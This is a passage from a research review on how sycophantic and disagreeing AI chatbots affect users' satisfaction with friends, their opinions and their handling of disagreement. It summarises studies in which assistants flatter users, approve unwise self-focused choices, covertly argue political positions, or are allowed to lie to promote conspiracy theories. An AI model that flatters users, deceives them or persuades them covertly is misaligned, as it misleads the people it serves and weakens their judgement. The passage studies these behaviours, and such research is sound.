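Someone who has to split $1,000 in an experiment has held their opinion for a minute or two and has little pride invested in it, while someone who thinks a friend has wronged them may have been going over the argument for days. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices on matters closer to their identity. Their moral tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, came closest to testing this. In those tasks the gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero or from the result for the other tasks.

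A chatbot can also give an investor the past returns of shares, but when a user describes a quarrel, it can't supply a fact the user has left out, however balanced its answer is.

A narrower gap might even be a bad sign in a quarrel. Suppose one person feels guilty about how they treated a friend and another feels entirely justified. An assistant that tells both of them they acted reasonably would narrow the gap by persuading the first not to apologise. We would need to know who had been in the wrong to judge whether that was an improvement.

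The experiment measured people's decisions, not how they treat someone who disagrees with them. Participants did ten tasks in about an hour, and the effect was about as large in the last five as in the first five. This suggests the effect does not wear off within an hour, but it is weak evidence about months of use.

### The claim that chatbots moderate opinion

Some commentators argue that chatbots also pull people together on politics. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reported that all the leading chatbots steer people away from extreme positions and closer to experts' views. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. The effect remained when the chatbot knew the user's politics. The analysis used data from the Cooperative Election Study, an American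 survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explained that Burn-Murdoch had used language models to play the users in these conversations, so no people took part. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80 per cent of the old one and 20 per cent of the chatbot's. On a scale from 0 to 100, a hardliner at 95 who hears a reply at 55 would therefore move to 87. Under this rule, any chatbot with milder views than a hardliner will appear to moderate that hardliner. The size of the change is an assumption, and Rosen-Birch argued that the cited persuasion research does not justify it.

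Rosen-Birch also objected that sycophancy gives no reason to expect chatbots to bring opinions together. Conlon and Schwardmann's results show that sycophantic chatbots can do so, at least for economic decisions. Burn-Murdoch's analysis shows only that the chatbots' replies tended to be less extreme than the views of the most partisan users. Such replies are necessary for moderation, but real users might dismiss them or remember only the parts they liked.

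Other research supports this more limited finding. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. This caution may have a commercial reason. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarises Burn-Murdoch's argument that AI companies have customers who want accurate information and hold them responsible for mistakes, whereas social media companies profit from attention and can blame their users for what appears on their platforms.

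The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that tests of this kind typically ignore personalisation, such as ChatGPT using stored information about where a user works when they ask how to vote. A model could therefore write balanced essays for researchers and still favour a regular user's side.

The gun-control experiment by Rathje and colleagues is better evidence about users because it tested real people. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly entrench or moderate their views. Critics of sycophancy fear the first effect, and Burn-Murdoch suggests the second.

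## Experiments lasting weeks

Most experiments on agreeable chatbots end within an hour, before anyone could get used to the agreement. The main exception is a three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants who discussed personal problems with an agreeable assistant were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than participants who used a neutral one. But the trial did not test how they reacted to disagreement.

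### The support people want from friends

Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important four kinds of support would be if they talked to someone close to them, and the others did the same for an AI chatbot. In a second experiment, 391 people discussed such a situation with an agreeing or a neutral assistant and rated the support they had received. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d.

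| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI | How much more the agreeing assistant gave than the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

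Agreement added most to the kinds of support that people mainly look for in friends and family, and did not make the assistant seem more informative. But nobody in the second experiment rated a friend, so the experiment can't show that the assistant was as comforting as one.

People who go to a friend for comfort may also hear an objection. A woman might call her sister for sympathy after a row at work and learn that she had been rude to her boss. If an assistant has already sympathised with her, she has less reason to call.

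### Expecting a friend to be harder work

In the next experiment, 592 people named the friend, relative or partner they would normally ask about their situation. They discussed the situation with one of the two assistants and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the agreeing assistant expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

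Both effects were small, but slightly larger when people had named a friend or relative (0.21 and 0.29) rather than a romantic partner. How close they felt to that person made no significant difference.

People can be bad at predicting how such conversations will go. In the experiments by Wald and colleagues, strangers who disagreed got on much better than they had expected. Participants here might also have found their friends easier to talk to than they feared, but only by talking to them.

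The feeling of having talked enough may matter more than the expected effort. That feeling is welcome if the assistant has solved the problem. But in the simulations of constant agreement, honest reports from other people could correct a user whom the chatbot had misled, and someone who feels she has talked enough is less likely to seek those reports. Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether participants later talked to the person they had named.

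### Twelve conversations in three weeks

For the long trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o.

People with an assistant had four conversations a week, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. In every topic, the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns, and the assistant remembered nothing from earlier ones. About 84 per cent of these participants completed all 12 conversations.

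The table compares the agreeing assistant with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Result with the agreeing assistant | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (1 to 7) | Lower: 5.51, compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Preference for asking close people rather than the assistant for advice | Weaker by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| How much more people felt understood by others than by the assistant | Smaller: 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 | 0.25 |
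| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

The difference in satisfaction is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. Both groups were still fairly satisfied with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction beforehand as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference about whom to ask for advice changed significantly.

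The groups differed in that preference early in the trial and continued to differ for all three weeks. If people were gradually losing a skill, we would expect the difference to grow, although three weeks may be too short to see it. People's sense that the assistant understood them was the only measure that rose during the trial. It rose with both the agreeing and the neutral assistant, but faster with the agreeing one.

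People with the agreeing assistant did not feel significantly less understood by their friends, so the smaller gap between friends and assistant came mostly from feeling better understood by the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends then seemed worse by comparison. In their analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups, because the researchers did not randomly assign the size of the gap. Someone who had fallen out with a friend that month might have felt both less satisfied with people and better understood by the assistant.

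The participants' relationships may also have become worse. The agreeing assistant gave more self-focused advice than the other two, and its users were more inclined to act on that advice. Someone who refused to help a friend, with the assistant's approval, might have found the friend less friendly the following week. She would then be dissatisfied because the friendship had worsened, without any change in her standards.

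People seem to act on such advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, about 75 per cent said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. By then, they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. The study relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and one conversation can't show the effects of regular use.

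### The missing comparisons

The neutral assistant may have raised satisfaction, perhaps by helping people see a friend's point of view, while the agreeing one left it unchanged. The trial's group without an assistant could help rule this out, but the article's main text gives the satisfaction result only for the agreeing and neutral assistants. The group without an assistant also completed surveys only at the start and end, with no task in between, while the others answered questions every week. People in that group may also have kept using assistants of their own.

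They couldn't serve as a comparison for the preference about advice either, because the weekly question asked about the assistant each participant had been given. The survey at the start had asked about AI chatbots in general. The trial therefore shows that people leaned more towards the agreeing assistant than towards the neutral one, but not how much either group's preference had changed since before the trial.

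The main text also reports how people experienced their conversations with the challenging assistant. They felt less understood by it than by the agreeing assistant, found it less helpful and felt less good afterwards. Over three weeks of talking to an assistant four times a week, though, the agreeing assistant's effect on emotional well-being did not measurably differ from that of either of the others. The main text doesn't report whether the challenging assistant left people more or less satisfied with their friends than the agreeing one did, which would be useful to know.

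The trial included no teenagers. Adults with weaker social networks did not respond differently than other adults on any of the four main outcomes. Satisfaction was not one of these outcomes, so the effect on satisfaction could still have been larger for isolated people.

The trial probably gave participants more sycophantic advice than most people receive, since they discussed a doubtful decision every other day. But three weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant, and assistants that remember their users may have stronger effects.

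### Dissatisfaction and intolerance

People who find others less satisfying may still be able to take criticism from them. Suppose a man tells his brother about a quarrel with a neighbour. The brother interrupts and misunderstands, and the man finds him much more tiring than the chatbot. He may still change his mind when his brother says that the neighbour had a point. Another man may be delighted with his friends because they never contradict him. He would score higher on satisfaction, but that score would not show how he handles an objection.

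Ibrahim and colleagues list no outcome that measured how people handled a disagreement or whether they learned from one. The closest was intellectual humility, people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. With about 340 people in each group, the trial had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and it found practically no difference. This is some evidence against the fear, at least over three weeks. But people rated themselves, and someone can think they are open-minded and still get defensive at the next objection.

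Dissatisfaction could still lead to intolerance if people began to avoid their friends. Participants did not spend less time with others during the trial, but friends can spend an evening together without mentioning a quarrel. If people had already talked the quarrel through with an assistant, they would spend as much time with their friends as before but no longer hear their useful objections.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, comes closer to describing the feared change. It suggests that users may start seeking reassurance, or replace people with the companion, when instant affirmation becomes easier than tolerating disagreement. This is an interpretation of teenagers' behaviour that the study did not test experimentally.

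### Other trials of repeated use

Longer trials of other kinds of chatbot show that effects can change with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer and more personal for some people and colder and more formal for others.

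On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But people who had used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and after four weeks their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher than that of the others. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on this desire a month later. An experiment with one conversation would therefore have overstated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot and missed some of the attachment to it.

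Warmth and agreement may have different long-term effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the decline was faster with the warm versions. In Ibrahim's trial of sycophancy, people felt more understood over time. The difference might come from the kind of conversation, since Ibrahim's participants always brought a personal dilemma, while some of Kirk's discussed British politics.

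The warm versions had no significant effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10, so a large loss of connection over a month is unlikely.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a trial that recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, of whom 981 finished. By the end, participants were less lonely but also socialised less. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) caution in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less than lighter users, but participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have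 chatted for longer.

Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. They linked even small increases in chatbot use to loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. A year is a more realistic period than four weeks, but the survey did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so it also cannot show whether chatbot use caused the loneliness.

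Two trials included people who used no chatbot. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing a short journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week trial in which a chatbot reduced loneliness compared with no intervention and made students feel more connected to their university. Neither trial measured the effect of agreement, because neither compared an agreeing chatbot with a less agreeable one.

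*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, bears more directly on whom people ask for advice. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot knew nothing about the user, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third had the user's answers to a long questionnaire. Afterwards, people who had used the first two versions were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. Those whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers did not show this decline.

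Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so replaces a friend less easily, but they did not test this explanation. They also had no group without AI, so five days of questions about asking for advice might have changed people's answers even without a chatbot. Still, the decline is consistent with the weaker preference for close people in Ibrahim's trial, and it suggests that a chatbot can compete with friends as an adviser even when it is not instructed to flatter.

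Disagreement may have a more lasting effect on opinions than agreement does. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI system talked with people and tried to strengthen or weaken their political views. Attempts to weaken them reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This is another sign that agreeable and critical chatbots affect people differently partly because agreeable ones don't offer criticism. But the finding concerns changes in judgement, and someone who has lost confidence in one opinion has not necessarily become better at hearing objections to the next.

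### What a direct test would need

A direct test would have to measure how people respond when another person contradicts them, before and after months of using an assistant. The person who objects should not know which assistant the participant has used, and should sincerely hold the opposing view, because people respond differently to a devil's advocate. The topic should be one the participant has never discussed with the assistant, because a firmer opinion can look like a weaker ability to reconsider, as in the simulations.

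Researchers could vary the quality of the objections and see whether participants respond to it. Counting how often people change their minds would not be enough, since some people give in to everyone. Suppose one group revises its answer after 60 per cent of sound objections and 20 per cent of unsound ones, a difference of 40 percentage points. A group that revises after 70 per cent of both changes its mind more often but isn't learning from the arguments, and neither is a group that revises after 10 per cent of both. A fall in this difference would be good evidence that people had become worse at using disagreement.

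This measure requires questions whose answers researchers can check, and everyday criticism seldom involves such questions, so the test should also include a conversation in which a friend complains about something the participant did. Observers could record whether the participant interrupts, changes the subject or can repeat the complaint accurately, and the friend could say whether they felt heard. Later, researchers could ask whether the participant had acted on any part of the complaint.

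*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) shows that researchers can observe how people talk to each other after using a chatbot. Participants discussed a subject with a chatbot and then with another person. Those whose chatbot had reinforced their views used more expressions of agreement in the second conversation. They may have been more open to the other person, or they may have been avoiding an argument, so counting these expressions can't replace testing what people learn.

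Researchers would also need to record how much sycophancy each participant receives, because little of an intended treatment may reach people in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to a new assistant and were then randomly assigned to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject.

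The eight-week experiment moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Sycophancy can appear in conversations on many more subjects, but the kind most relevant here may also be rare. In Anthropic's records, sycophantic relationship advice occurred in fewer than two of every thousand conversations with Claude. If such advice were spread evenly across users, at least 85 per cent of people who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would never receive any. A trial of ordinary use would have to recruit people who regularly ask for relationship advice, or it might find no effect because few participants had received sycophantic advice.

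A difference in satisfaction appeared within three weeks, but nobody knows how quickly people's ability to handle disagreement would fade, if at all. An experiment lasting six months to a year, with tests every month or two, would show whether the groups come to differ in that ability. A final test some months after everyone had returned to their usual assistant would show whether any loss lasted.

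Keeping people in a study that long is difficult but probably possible. About 81 per cent of Velez and colleagues' participants stayed through the final survey, compared with 39 per cent of those recruited for the ChatGPT trial. To finish with 400 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would have to recruit about 500 per group at the first retention rate and more than 1,000 at the second.

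Researchers could run such an experiment without making anyone's assistant more sycophantic. They could let some people who already use an ordinary assistant for personal advice keep it, give others a version that flatters less, and pay a third group to do without one for personal matters. If the groups differed only in how they judged the quarrels they had brought to the assistant, its advice would have changed those judgements. If they also differed in how they responded to a stranger's sound objection on an unrelated subject, that would be the loss Perry fears.

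## Experiments with assistants that disagree

If agreeable assistants deprive people of objections, an assistant that objects could supply them. This would help only if people were willing to use it and its objections had some of the benefits of a friend's. Researchers have found that people like such assistants less than agreeable ones, but that a chatbot which argues openly can change people's minds, sometimes for months.

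### Choosing among three assistants

In the last experiment of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 Americans tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Each person described a situation they wanted advice on and had a three-turn conversation with each assistant. The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C, with no indication of how they differed. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

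Of the three assistants, 54.6 per cent of people chose to continue with the agreeing one, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Judging by the reported test statistic, about 25 and 20 per cent chose the other two, so at most about a quarter chose the challenging one.

People who chose the agreeing assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often called it the most objective. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a style won't solve the problem, and that companies will probably have to change the models themselves.

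That may be too pessimistic, since the question was about which assistant people wanted to keep talking to. Someone could enjoy talking to the agreeing assistant and still consult a more critical one before leaving a job. Participants also had only three turns to discover that a critical assistant was worth having. Still, in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people also consistently preferred and chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them.

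Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The model without special instructions had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

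People's feeling that they learned something is a poor measure of learning, and longer answers would be expected when a chatbot asks awkward questions. But the replies at least show that people engaged with the challenge when they could have dismissed it.

Getting an assistant to disagree is fairly easy. Lee also cites a simulation from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8 per cent. Getting people to want that instruction is harder, and Lee argues that assistants are agreeable partly because many users choose agreement.

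### The cost of objecting politely

People might dislike challenging assistants because the researchers made the assistants contrary. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a milder kind. They instructed an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini to stay respectful, judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A second version was mildly sycophantic, a third was strongly sycophantic, and a fourth had no instructions about how to treat the user's views.

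Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions with a simulated user, which repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and argued for wrong ones. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The table gives the share of factual questions each version still answered correctly after the challenges, and what happened to people's opinions in the discussions.

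| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions that made the opinion more extreme | Discussions that lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The version that best resisted pressure was the least popular. People rated it 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction (3.76 vs. 4.41) and trust (3.73 vs. 4.26).

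Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no demand for extra flattery in their decision tasks. People seem to mind losing the agreement they are used to more than they value extra agreement.

Nobody in the discussions saw the factual test, so these ratings don't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. The instructions changed both the assistant's warmth and its readiness to agree, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people objected to the disagreement itself or to the change in warmth. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* showed that a critic can sound more open to someone's point of view while keeping the same conclusion. An objective assistant rewritten that way might lose much less approval.

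The effects on opinion were modest. People changed their rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, and this share did not differ significantly between the versions. The objective version lowered confidence more often than the ordinary one, as one would hope of a good critic. But the strongly sycophantic version also lowered it in nearly a tenth of discussions, and the overall difference between the four versions fell just short of significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

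Another 198 people did a task in which criticism had an obvious use. They wrote an email of complaint about the wrong headphones and another about noisy neighbours, got feedback from one of the four versions, and revised their drafts. Those with the objective version added an average of 15 words, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. Scores from an automatic grader rose by about 0.3 points out of 5 overall. Final quality did not differ significantly between the groups, though a short email of complaint may not leave much room for improvement.

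### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a disagreeing chatbot can change firmly held beliefs. Many psychologists had thought that facts would make little difference to people who believe conspiracy theories, because the theories meet needs such as feeling certain or special. Costello and colleagues suspected that the facts presented to believers had been too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced them.

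Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with the model over three rounds of messages. The researchers had given the model each participant's reasons for believing the theory and instructed it to persuade the participant to stop believing it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average.

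Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most of the believers did not change sides. In the original analysis of the first experiment, 27 per cent of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of those who had discussed something else. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, call changing sides a belief switch, and distinguish it from a belief shift, in which someone only becomes more or less convinced.

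Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Science has since issued an expression of concern, after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their data. According to Phelan, who summarised the notice for the journal's publisher, they had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and an error in the code for merging data had added extra rows to the published data set. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,094 people, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent.

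Later experiments also support the main finding. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presential election. Conversations that addressed each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Contradiction evidently works better when it comes with reasons, as in the experiments with children.

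PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that arguing with an AI can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognise it as an AI. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an experiment in which the reduction in belief lasted and participants also came to think better of Jewish people.

A chatbot can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers had told the model it could lie. It shifted average belief substantially in both directions, and people found it more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against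 it.

People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot have therefore not necessarily reasoned well. An assistant that disagrees helps only if it is right, or at least if the user can tell when it is wrong. The results did favour the truth in some ways. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguments for one, and later corrections undid the false persuasion. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

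### One open argument and eight weeks of asides

A disagreeing assistant could argue less directly, by tactfully mentioning an objection whenever one was relevant. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant quietly argued against users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The results suggest that this approach would achieve very little. At the end of the experiment, some of the people who had used an unmodified assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

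Velez and colleagues illustrated the results by treating support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. The open conversation moved 21 per cent of the votes towards the side the chatbot argued for. Eight weeks of covert argument moved 1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

The covert group was persuaded less partly because many people in it never encountered the argument. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.07 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the argument encountered it more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

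The same assistant could be persuasive when people used it specifically to discuss a subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to it about social media. Those whose assistant described social media positively ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable towards it than those whose assistant gave a balanced account. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10.

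Covert argument also lacks most of what Perry values in friction, because someone who doesn't notice an objection has no need to answer it or explain themselves. Even though the argument was subtle, people in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. An assistant that raised objections only in passing might lose some goodwill without changing many minds.

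### How people can distrust a critic and still change their minds

People often discount an AI that contradicts them. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments on how people react to an AI's recommendations. Participants tended to dismiss a suggestion that contradicted them when events had gone as they expected, and they often assumed that the AI was malfunctioning. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw the disagreeing chatbots as highly biased.

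Chatbots seem able to persuade people who distrust them. Velez and colleagues found that the openly arguing chatbot changed people's opinions even though they clearly recognized that it was trying to persuade them. They also rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot that chatted about autumn.

The two findings are compatible, because people who distrust a source usually still give its arguments some weight. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure of a conspiracy theory and hears evidence that would be four times as likely if the theory were false as if it were true. If she takes the evidence at face value, her confidence falls to 50 per cent. If she rates the chatbot as biased because she suspects it chose its facts to suit its case, she might treat the evidence as only twice as likely, and her confidence would still fall to 67 per cent.

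Costello and colleagues' original results fit this account. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief also fell by around 10 points among those with minimal trust in it. The kind of disagreement matters too. A bare recommendation gives people nothing to examine, so they have to decide whether the machine is reliable, and if nothing seems wrong they will probably keep their own answer. The chatbot in the conspiracy experiments responded to the evidence people had put forward, and they could judge its reply for themselves to some extent.

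The persuasion experiments also did not test whether people would choose to listen. Participants had agreed to take part and were usually paid to finish, whereas a user at home can close the window or switch to an assistant that agrees. If only 20 per cent of users kept an assistant that argued with them, and each of those users moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the average shift across all users would be about 0.07 standard deviations. The people who kept it might also be the ones who already listen to critics.

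### Chatbots as devil's advocates

In the earlier experiments with human groups, people who faced an assigned devil's advocate thought less openly than those who faced a sincere dissenter. A chatbot told to disagree is much like the devil's advocate. But it is cheap to use, it can keep disagreeing indefinitely, and no member of the group has to risk being unpopular.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups make decisions with recommendations from one AI model while a language model acted as a critic. The critic opposed either the recommendation or the group's majority view, and only some versions could respond to what members said. The researchers found some evidence that a critic of the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, following good advice and overruling bad advice.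 Members rated the critics that could respond as more collaborative, and having a critic did not usually make the task feel like much more work.

The experiment compared versions of a machine critic with one another and with no critic. It included no condition with a colleague who sincerely disagreed, so it can't show whether the machine has the weakness Nemeth found in human devil's advocates.

How a company designs the critic could matter here. Unlike a devil's advocate, the objective version in Naveed and Fain's study was supposed to disagree only when there were grounds to. If a critic does this reliably, its disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong, as a sincere dissenter's is, whether or not the model has beliefs.

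### Practising for arguments with people

These experiments all measured what people thought of an assistant, an opinion or a decision. In *Rehearsal* (2024), Shaikh, Chai and colleagues tested whether practising with a machine changes how people behave in a conflict with a person. They built a system that plays the other side in a dispute, such as a quarrel at work. Users can go back and try a different reply to see how the other side would have responded, and the system gives them feedback on their approach. The system draws on a theory of conflict resolution that distinguishes appeals to people's interests from appeals to rights and to power.

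Forty people took part. Some practised with the system, and the others studied lecture material on the same theory. Each then faced a conflict, without the system's help, with a real person who was working with the researchers. Compared with the lecture group, those who had practised used 67 per cent fewer competitive moves that escalate a conflict and twice as many cooperative ones.

This is direct evidence that a skill practised with a machine can carry over to dealing with people, but it comes from a small sample, a staged dispute with a stranger and a test soon after the training. The system also taught people as they practised, so the feedback may have helped more than the disagreement did. An ordinary assistant set to challenge its user would provide the disagreement without the teaching. The experiment also measured how people behaved, and a person can stay calm and make cooperative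 offers without learning anything from what the other side says.

*Designed to Agree*, an article on how chatbots affect social cohesion, describes an experiment in which people showed more intellectual humility after talking to a chatbot, even though they knew it was an AI. They were also more willing to engage with human partners who disagreed with them. This willingness is a useful first step, but it doesn't show how they would cope once the other person started to object.

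Arguing with a chatbot carries almost no social risk. The user can't lose its friendship, hurt its feelings in a way that affects her later, or be embarrassed in front of it as she might be in front of a colleague. This could make it a good way to practise arguing. With nobody watching, people may be less afraid of looking incompetent and find it easier to consider whether the objection is right.

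The same safety could make the practice useless. When a friend says "you let me down", the argument is often simple, and the hard part is hearing it from someone whose opinion matters. A user who finds a chatbot's criticism unpleasant can end the conversation or tell the chatbot to be nicer. She also doesn't have to make amends to it, so she gets little practice in the accountability Perry has in mind.

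Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what people find difficult. If they mostly lack the words, as Minson's advice implies, a machine can probably help, and *Rehearsal* offers some evidence of this. If they mostly can't stand the discomfort, a machine would have to make them uncomfortable to help. Naveed and Fain's study hints that a machine can do this, since people felt less respected by a program even though it was instructed to be respectful. But its respect rating of 3.66 out of 5 was still above the middle of the scale, and the program probably stung much less than a friend's complaint would.

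An experiment could compare people who use a machine critic for several months with people who regularly argue with others who sincerely disagree with them. If the machine-critic group then took a stranger's sound objection as well as the other group did but got defensive with a friend, the practice would have taught them to handle arguments without preparing them for arguments with people they care about.
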